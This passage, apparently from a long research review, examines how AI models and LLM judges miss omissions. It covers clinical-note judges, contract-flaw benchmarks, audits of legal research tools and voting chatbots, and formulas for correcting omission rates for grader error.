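weight on token i = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and the sum runs over all available tokens. The weights add up to 1 across these tokens. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so it can't receive any weight.

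To test this, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also reveals how many lines are missing and where. The marker also can't serve as a remedy, because anyone who could place it correctly would already have found the omission.

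All 14 models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Reasoning added only 2.7 points for Claude and 7.6 for Gemini, but on the word lists of Chen, Chen and colleagues it nearly closed a similar gap for a newer model, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Grading a legal answer is also harder because a condition can be worded in many ways and the grader has no complete version of the same answer to compare it with.

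### Clinical notes with one planted error

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a much closer test, which measured whether LLM judges notice when a clinical note lacks something established in the consultation transcript. Many doctors now use AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Scribe companies often check these notes with an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems.

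The researchers first needed notes that were known to be complete. They could not use notes written by doctors, because their automated audit of 98 of them found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the larger group, missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy. The researchers therefore had models extract a list of facts from each transcript, audit the list, and repair the note to match it. They then made copies of each repaired note and planted a single error in each copy.

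This produced 500 pairs of notes. In 298 the flawed copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. The main analysis used 495 of the pairs, along with the 112 clean notes from which the flawed copies were made.

Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. The set therefore also includes notes that still contain a fragment of the fact, or a full restatement of it under another heading.

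The eight judge designs were the combinations of three two-way choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note (faithfulness), or also whether anything important was missing (completeness). It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model without reasoning.

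The main measure, *paired discrimination*, compares a judge's verdicts on the two notes in a pair:

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the results when the judge receives only one note, as it would in practice.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination: added or altered | Discrimination: omitted | Omissions detected | False alarms |
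|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
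| Both | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was good at detecting added or altered content but close to chance at detecting omissions. The two designs that detected about 40% of omissions also flagged about a third of the complete notes (last column), so a flag from either is weak evidence of an omission.

The gap also appeared with a judge from another family, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked once for a score covering both faithfulness and completeness, it reached 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.68 on omissions. But it detected 20% of the omissions with only 2% false alarms, and none of the eight original designs came close to that. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model, and a stronger judge may find more omissions. The paper also cites a study of mental-health chatbots that found the opposite pattern, although with a different task and measure.

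### Rewording, voting and prompt search

As the table shows, asking the judge eight times instead of once improved discrimination slightly but didn't produce a usable detector. Telling the judge to check completeness raised both detection and false alarms.

An experiment on prompt wording had a clearer result. It tested a judge from Composo, the researchers' own company, which sells evaluation tools. The judge's prompt included a statement that omissions are not errors. Detection fell from 16.4% to 13.1% after that statement was deleted. Adding an explicit instruction to report significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. The instruction is therefore worth including, although the judge still missed about three-quarters of omissions and flagged about one in eight complete notes. A longer prompt with eight worked examples produced lower rates of both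 detection (8.4%) and false alarms (2.7%).

The researchers also used an automatic optimizer to rewrite the prompts. It tested each prompt on examples, used a description of the mistakes to revise it, and kept revisions that scored better. None of the improvements held up on new notes. However, one of the new prompts instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. The judge could not follow that instruction because it was running without reasoning and with a short output limit.

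### Checking one fact at a time

One of the study's comparison judges, unlike the rest, did better on omissions (paired discrimination of 0.81) than on added or altered content (0.71). It used a common method in which a model extracts facts from the source, about 62 per consultation here, and checks whether the text covers each one. At first it was useless as a detector because it flagged every note that lacked even one of these facts, including 98.7% of the complete notes. With a better threshold, it detected 20.9% of omissions with a 10% false-alarm rate.

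The researchers' own pipeline keeps the separate checks and changes how they lead to a decision:

1. A model extracts the clinically important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and a further step rechecks the absences.
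4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

SPEC, the system for unemployment claims, uses a similar checklist to look for gaps in a user's facts.

How the verdicts are combined matters as much as the list of facts. On average, complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. In a subset of 151 pairs, averaging the verdicts detected 7.6% of omissions with a 2.1% false-alarm rate. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate. This grader's results support using gates for critical requirements.

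The other successful method ran the optimizer's single-call list-and-check prompt with reasoning and a much larger output limit. With these changes, nearly all complete notes scored 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
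| Detected when the note restates the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Price per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single call finds more, but its flag leaves a reviewer to reread the whole note. The pipeline's flag might name a missing allergy, which the reviewer can verify in seconds. The pipeline's severity grades are less dependable. A physician regraded ten of the facts behind its flags without seeing its grades, and judged all ten clinically material but only one critical.

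Even the better of the two methods misses more than 60% of the omissions. The pipeline is also poor at detecting false statements, because an invented fact does not reduce the number of true facts that a note covers. It needs a second judge for errors, which is another reason to score completeness and correctness separately.

The pipeline might have done well only because it lists facts from transcripts, which is also how the researchers built the test. They answer that the common recipe, with different prompts, did about as well at telling the notes in a pair apart. They also had a physician review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed. The physician did not know which system gave which verdict and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and the researchers settled on both flagging rules after seeing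 some of the results.

### List, verdicts and reasoning

The pipeline makes many calls, while the original judges each made one short call, so the pipeline's advantage might come from extra computation. The researchers tested this on the subset of 151 pairs by allowing reasoning with several prompts. The figures are for paired discrimination on omissions.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With high reasoning |
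|---|---|---|
| Open question about faithfulness and completeness | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| The same question, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Prompt with eight worked examples | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The optimizer's list-and-check prompt | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.79 | Not reported |

Letting the judge reason closed about half the gap between asking an open question and asking for a separate verdict on each fact. Giving the judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score closed about a third. Even with both changes, the judge did worse than the version that had to give a verdict on every fact without reasoning.

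The study's most practical finding for legal graders is that a lawyer's list of required points is much more useful when the prompt asks whether each point is present, one at a time, than when it includes the whole list and asks for a grade out of ten.

Reasoning also improved the judges' discrimination on added and altered content, so the imbalance remained. The subset contains only 20 such pairs, too few to estimate the size of the effect.

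### How well people do

The researchers collected results on human reviewers from other studies rather than testing reviewers themselves. In one study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions. Radiologists looking for missing words in reports found between 42% and 92% of them. That task is easier because a missing word often makes the sentence look wrong.

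These tasks differ too much to rank people against models. The results suggest that people miss omissions, but not much more than they miss other errors, whereas the model judges were good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other. The results also give less reason to assume that a human check makes an omission rate accurate. A lawyer who reads a chatbot's answer without a list of what it should contain may miss the absent dollar amount as easily as the physicians missed absent advice.

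### Contracts with terms removed

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in contracts from two public collections, one of commercial contracts and one made up mostly of nondisclosure agreements. This produced more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were of five kinds: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, structural flaws and inconsistency. Each kind had one version that conflicted with the law and one that conflicted with another part of the contract. Three language-technology researchers reviewed a quarter of the alterations and accepted 98.6%. A legal expert had confirmed only that the categories were realistic.

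In the simplest task, models judged whether a contract contained any discrepancy. They received the original along with the altered version, so the task resembles finding the deleted lines in *AbsenceBench*. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on the nondisclosure agreements are the most informative. The last row shows how often it also flagged sound contracts, derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

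| Contract contains | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Structural flaw | 83% |
| Inconsistent terminology | 80% |
| Inconsistency | 79% |
| Ambiguity | 69% |
| Omission | 63% |
| No flaw | About 60% |

The table includes only the versions of each flaw that conflicted with the law. The model detected four kinds of flaw better than chance, but flagged contracts with an omission hardly more often than sound ones. The same pattern appeared in the clinical notes.

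The other results are less clear. On the commercial contracts, none of the four models could reliably tell flawed contracts from sound ones, so there was little detection to compare. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the flawed commercial contracts but, by the same calculation, also flagged about 95% of the sound ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 flagged sound contracts more often than flawed ones, which suggests that something other than the planted flaw drove their answers. Roy Choudhury and colleagues emphasize the low F1 scores for legal omissions in the nondisclosure agreements. Those scores are lower partly because the omission group contained a smaller share of flawed contracts, which reduces precision even if the model detects flaws equally well.

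Models also had to locate each flaw and explain it. Two LLM judges, which could see the original wording, scored the explanations from 0 to 5. Explanations generally scored about 4 for clarity, but explanations of omissions often scored below 1.5 for completeness. A model might therefore highlight the right clause without explaining which term is missing or why that matters. When a flaw broke a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. All four models are now old, and none was among the strongest even in late 2025.

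CLAUSE tests contract review rather than the grading of answers. Studies of legal grading give other reasons for caution, though they don't isolate omissions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal, which includes writing a judgment. The LLM judges' assessments often differed from those of the official examining committee, much as the automatic scores in *LegalScope* differed from lawyers' scores.

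### From clinical notes to legal answers

A judge grading a note can build its own checklist from the transcript, which contains every fact the note should record. But the pedestrian's question contains none of the five conditions on suing, so the checklist for grading an answer has to come from the law. The judge's chance of noticing an omission depends on who supplies that checklist.

If a lawyer has written the answer key, the judge only has to do the pipeline's third step. That should be easier than the clinical task, because the list is already correct and much shorter. A shorter list helps because each check can produce a false alarm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge wrongly marks a present point as absent 1% of the time, independently for each point. It would then flag about 5% of complete answers as incomplete with a five-point key, and about 32% with a 38-point list.

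If the judge has the statute but no key, it must extract the conditions itself and could easily miss the definite sum, which is explicit only in the regulation. With neither a key nor the law, the judge has to recall the conditions unprompted and may miss the same ones as the model it is grading, so its verdict that an answer is complete would be very weak evidence.

Many of the legal benchmarks described earlier give the judge a list of points, so the near-chance results for open questions don't apply to them directly. The results matter more for anyone who asks a model, "Is this legal answer complete?"

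The hardest case in the clinical study was a missing fact that the note restated under another heading, which both methods almost always failed to flag. This is less of a problem in law, because a legal answer key normally requires only that the answer state the point somewhere. A judge that finds the six-month limit in the last paragraph should mark it present. Hints are more difficult to grade. For example, an answer might never say that the claim needs a dollar amount but mention "a claim for $15,000, for example" near the end. Whoever writes the key has to decide whether that counts as stating the requirement.

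Testing judges of legal answers directly would take little work. The 46-word answer quoted earlier contains all five conditions. Deleting "for a specific dollar amount" leaves a grammatical answer with one condition missing, and similar edits remove each of the others. Researchers could write the complete answer in many ways, make five versions of each that omit one condition apiece, and give them all to a judge with an answer key, with only the statute, and with neither. They would also need to include many complete answers to measure false alarms.

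### Correcting an omission rate for grader error

A judge's mistakes carry over into any omission rate based on its flags. The share of answers it flags combines real omissions that it detected with complete answers that it flagged by mistake:

measured rate = detection × true rate + false alarms × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) / (detection − false alarms)

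The rate here is an answer omission rate, since the judge flags whole answers. The table applies the first formula to three graders from the clinical study, assuming for illustration that they would perform as well on legal answers as on clinical ones.

| Grader | Detection | False alarms | Reported when the truth is 10% | Reported when the truth is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge, asked once about both | 40.3% | 31.8% | 33% | 34% |
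| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 5% | 9% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 9% | 15% |

The yes/no judge barely distinguishes a chatbot that omits a condition in 30% of its answers from one that does so in 10%, and nearly all its flags on the better chatbot are false alarms. The pipeline reports rates that are much too low, but it shows a difference between the two chatbots.

In principle, the formula recovers the true rate from any of these reports. But it also multiplies random error, because it divides by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, so the corrected rate is unreliable when a judge barely separates flawed answers from sound ones. For the yes/no judge, the difference is 8.5 percentage points, so an error of one point in the measured rate becomes an error of almost 12 points in the corrected one. With 200 graded answers, chance alone would typically put the measured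 rate off by about three points and the corrected rate off by nearly 40. For the pipeline, the corrected rate would be off by about seven points.

The correction also fails if the detection and false-alarm rates were measured on a different kind of text. The clinical study tested its methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, about twice its earlier rate, but it also flagged 22.4% of the notes in which reviewers had found no problem, up from 2.7%. Some of those flags may be correct, because the reviewers could have missed omissions. But if all the notes in that second group were complete, applying the formula to them with the original rates would give an omission rate of 90% when the true rate was zero.

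False-alarm rates can differ between products too. On the commercial notes, the single call's rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. Suppose the scribes at those two extremes each omitted something in 10% of their notes, and the method detected 85% of those omissions for both. It would report omissions in 36% of one scribe's notes and 72% of the other's. A comparison of chatbots could go wrong in the same way if the judge makes more errors on one chatbot's writing style. To prevent this, lawyers would have to mark a random sample of each chatbot's answers against the key, including answers the judge had passed, so that each chatbot's results could be corrected using the judge's error rates for that chatbot.

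## What audits of deployed legal tools and chatbots show

In an audit, testers put questions to a deployed product and grade its answers. Researchers usually run benchmarks on a model in a controlled setting, but people with legal questions use products that combine a model with a search system, hidden instructions and filters. Any of these can affect which legal preconditions an answer includes.

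Audits are limited because testers usually write the questions themselves instead of taking them from real users. Testers also often lack a full answer key, which they need to count omissions. They don't learn what would have happened next, such as the user looking up the missing deadline or losing the claim.

### Legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve legal texts before answering, which their makers had advertised as a way to avoid invented law. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, also tested GPT-4 without retrieval. They publicly registered 202 questions in March 2024, before testing, so they could not choose questions that made the tools look bad. They finished testing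 in May.

Eighty of the questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded every answer by hand. An additional grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

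| Tool | Accurate | "Incomplete" | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 |

An answer counted as *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. The three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but still gave hallucinated answers to 17% to 33% of the questions.

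The middle column shows the share of answers that Magesh and colleagues called incomplete, meaning that the tool refused, gave irrelevant information, or made correct claims without citing authority for them. This is not an omission rate. Their grading instructions had a separate label, "partially correct", for answers that contained nothing false but left out relevant information, and they merged it into "correct" in the final analysis.

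If one of these tools had given the pedestrian the short answer quoted earlier, with valid citations to the Federal Tort Claims Act, the answer would have counted as accurate despite omitting the definite sum and the six-month deadline for suing. An answer with all five conditions but no citations would have counted as incomplete. The 131 accurate answers from Lexis+ AI therefore include an unknown number with omissions. Separating the two original labels would measure omissions more closely, although "partially correct" also covers answers that missed the substance of the question.

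The researchers counted some omissions as hallucinations. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited a decision of the state's supreme court, but left out that the court had struck down the law in that decision. This counted as a hallucination because the answer presented an invalid law as valid.

The ten questions closest to legal preconditions were about the local rules of particular federal courts, such as how many days' notice a party must give before serving a certain subpoena. Lexis+ AI answered eight of the ten accurately, GPT-4 four, Westlaw one and Ask Practical Law AI none. Ten questions are too few to rank the tools. The example question also asks about the notice period directly, so it tests whether a tool can find a condition on request, but not whether it would mention the condition unprompted.

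Tools that write less can also do better on a hallucination count. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and Magesh and colleagues note that a longer answer has more statements that could be false. A longer answer also has more room for conditions, so a company that shortened its answers to reduce hallucinations might increase omissions without this audit detecting it.

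These results describe the products as they were in spring 2024. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study.

### Voting rules and public chatbots

The legal right to vote has many preconditions, including registration deadlines, identification requirements and rules for returning a ballot by mail, which vary by state and change often. The audit that comes closest to measuring omission in public chatbots is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group.

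In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. This produced 1,800 answers, or 150 per model in each language. All the models were the developers' default free versions and could search the web. Before grading, they compiled an answer key for each question from official sources. Each key listed the basic answer and any relevant deadlines, procedures, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model first compared each answer with the key and suggested possible faults, and then seven analysts assigned the grades.

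In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in other ways.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Change in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than −20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | −24 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | −23 |

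The last four models gave only 150 answers each, so chance could explain the differences among them in English. The researchers also asked each question only once per model and language, and a chatbot may answer differently the next time. They used developer interfaces for every model except Muse Spark, and these interfaces may lack the hidden instructions, filters and election safeguards that the public chatbots have.

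The 16% only approximates the share of answers that omitted something. It includes vague or hedged answers that may have left nothing out. It also excludes answers that dropped a condition but were recorded as inaccurate, because the analysts' definition of an inaccurate answer included one that "states a conditional outcome as automatic". For example, some answers wrongly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, when some states restrict who may do this and punish violations as crimes. The analysts recorded this omitted precondition as a falsehood.

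In English, 29% of answers were not both accurate and complete, so the true answer omission rate was at most 29% if the analysts noticed every gap. It could be below 16% if many of the answers in that group were only hedged. But the analysts may have missed some omissions, especially if they relied on the language model's suggestions, since such models often miss omissions in other fields.

The severity of the omissions is also uncertain. De la Fuente and colleagues say in their summary that 12% of English answers, the outdated and inaccurate ones, could meaningfully mislead voters, and they describe the incomplete answers as lacking useful information. But their grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Some incomplete answers fit that definition, such as those that left out a deadline when the user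 had asked about procedure, or did not mention that voters without identification can cast a provisional ballot. Others lacked only a helpful detail. Grading critical requirements separately would have shown how many answers were of each kind.

Many of the outdated answers stated a legal condition but gave an old version of it. In 2026, Arizona voters whose signatures election officials could not verify had five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. All the models except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. Election Day was Tuesday, November 3, so the correct deadline was Sunday, November 8. A voter who relied on the old limit could have waited until Tuesday, November 10, two days too late. A grader who checked only whether an answer included a deadline would have missed this error.

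Other outdated answers made the law look stricter than it is. Models often gave Minnesota's old rule that an absentee ballot witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although since 2024 any adult US citizen can be a witness.

Citing official sources did not ensure a complete answer. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed widely in how much they relied on government pages, which made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's. However, only about a third of the answers with no citations were complete, which suggests that failing to search causes some omissions.

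These rates probably do not apply to the whole country, because the researchers chose states with recent legal changes, lawsuits or controversies. They could be worse for housing or benefits. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that elections attract far more official guidance and news coverage than most civic procedures, so chatbots have less material to draw on for those other procedures.

### The same rule in different questions

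Utah mail ballots have a field for four digits that identify the voter. The digits are technically required, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by verifying the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail. Of the 36 answers, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those also mentioned the signature check.

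This resembles the gap that Chen, Chen and colleagues found between judging an item and listing it. The models gave the information when the question pointed to it and usually left it out when it did not. But the chatbots could search the web, so the direct question may simply have led them to a page about the four digits. The missing detail was also less serious than a missed deadline, because a ballot without the digits could still count. The five answers that mentioned the digits but not the signature check may have done more harm than the 27 that mentioned neither, because a voter who could not supply the digits might have given up.

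The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and incomplete or unclear answers accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. These figures put the share of incomplete or unclear answers at about 27% in Spanish and 16% in English. The Spanish answers were as long as the English ones or longer, so length does not explain the gap. For "Can I vote by mail?", the share of good answers fell by 35 percentage points to 42%.

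De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but left it out of their answers. That is plausible because the same model often gave a fuller answer in English, but the models may have searched less, or less successfully, in Spanish. On separate questions about disputed election claims, about one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources, compared with about 3% in English. Giving a model the same official page with the English and Spanish versions of a question would show whether the gap comes from searching or from writing the answer.

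### Other tests of election answers

*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, an organization that works on US elections, describes two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google search. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. The second round had more types of question but covered three states instead of six, so the two rounds are not fully comparable.

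ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, so a 0% error rate did not mean that the answers were complete. The 88.9% figure measures the omission of candidates, not legal conditions, and the published results do not include a comparable figure for registration or mail voting.

States United also checked whether the answers mentioned the state's official election website, where a voter might find a missing condition. ChatGPT did so in 39.4% of its answers and Google in 55.6% of its written summaries. Partway through the second round, Google began replacing many summaries with bare lists of links. States United did not grade these lists for completeness in the same way, because they contained no answer to check for omissions. It is clearer to report the lists separately, as with refusals.

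The errors that de la Fuente and colleagues found a few months later may be consistent with the 0% result. States United mostly asked basic questions, such as when the primary was or how to register. De la Fuente and colleagues added questions about unusual or recently changed state rules, where an answer is more likely to be wrong and has more conditions to leave out.

Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, report that the Washington Post tested six chatbots using addresses in every US county. The test produced more than 3,000 guides, some of which listed nonexistent races or candidates who were not running. The chatbots failed to give the voter's congressional district 48% of the time. This omission concerns a fact about an address rather than a condition on voting.

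Chatbots also invented conditions in an earlier test, described in PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. In that 2024 test, four of five chatbots wrongly stated that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although Nevada had allowed Election Day registration since 2019. AI Democracy Projects, the group behind the test, worried in *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) that many partly correct answers could together make voting seem so complicated that people would give up. An invented deadline can directly cause people to give up by convincing them that it is too late to register when they are still eligible.

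### What court records can prove

Magesh and colleagues mention one decision about a chatbot's advice, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already traveled, but the airline's policy required him to apply before the trip.

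The chatbot's role is unusually clear because Moffatt had a screenshot of its answer and the tribunal accepted that he had relied on it. But the chatbot's error was a false statement about when he could apply, not an omission. If it had described the discount without mentioning timing, the screenshot would have contained nothing false, and he would have had to argue that the omission misled him. The condition also came from company policy rather than legislation.

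Courts more often encounter chatbots through errors in filings, such as the invented citations that Lou and Shin mention. A court can see those errors, but when a chatbot fails to mention a deadline, the court sees only that the claim arrived late.

The claimant also has little reason to submit the conversation as evidence. In *Encarnacion*, the court had to decide whether the claim stated a definite sum, and a chatbot's bad advice had no bearing on that question. A conversation might help show diligence in a request for equitable tolling, but not the extraordinary obstacle that tolling also requires. The number of reported cases that mention a chatbot's omission is therefore a poor measure of how often omissions cause people to lose their rights.

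Even with a complete record of the conversation, a claimant trying to prove that the omission caused the loss would have to show that nobody else had explained the condition and that they would have met it if they had known. Encarnacion, for example, would have had difficulty blaming a chatbot, because the Postal Service had explained the definite-sum requirement.

### Users who cannot spot the gap

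Magesh and colleagues tested tools meant for lawyers, but many people in court have no lawyer. According to figures that Lou and Shin collected, 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer, as do about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

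Lou and Shin criticize legal benchmarks for using questions that experts have tidied. This criticism matters most for people without a lawyer, who may bury the important fact in a long story or start from a popular misconception. This makes errors more likely, and these users are less able than a lawyer to catch them or judge how far to trust an answer. They may find an answer convincing because it sounds authoritative or agrees with what they already believed.

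Their own experiment supports only part of this argument. They added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from *LEXAM*. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. However, the experiment used old models and involved no users, and multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model would leave a condition out of a written answer.

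The argument is stronger for omissions than for false statements, because a user can look up a wrong deadline but has nothing to search for if the answer never mentions a condition. Judging by the Utah results, a voter who asked only how to vote by mail probably would not have learned about the four digits, though a voter who already knew to ask about them would probably have gotten a good answer.

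Lawyers can miss omissions too, as the mistake by Encarnacion's lawyers shows. Researchers could show lawyers and lay readers the same chatbot answers, some with a planted omission, and compare the two groups' detection and false-alarm rates. They could also ask readers what they would do next, which the audits of deployed products do not record.
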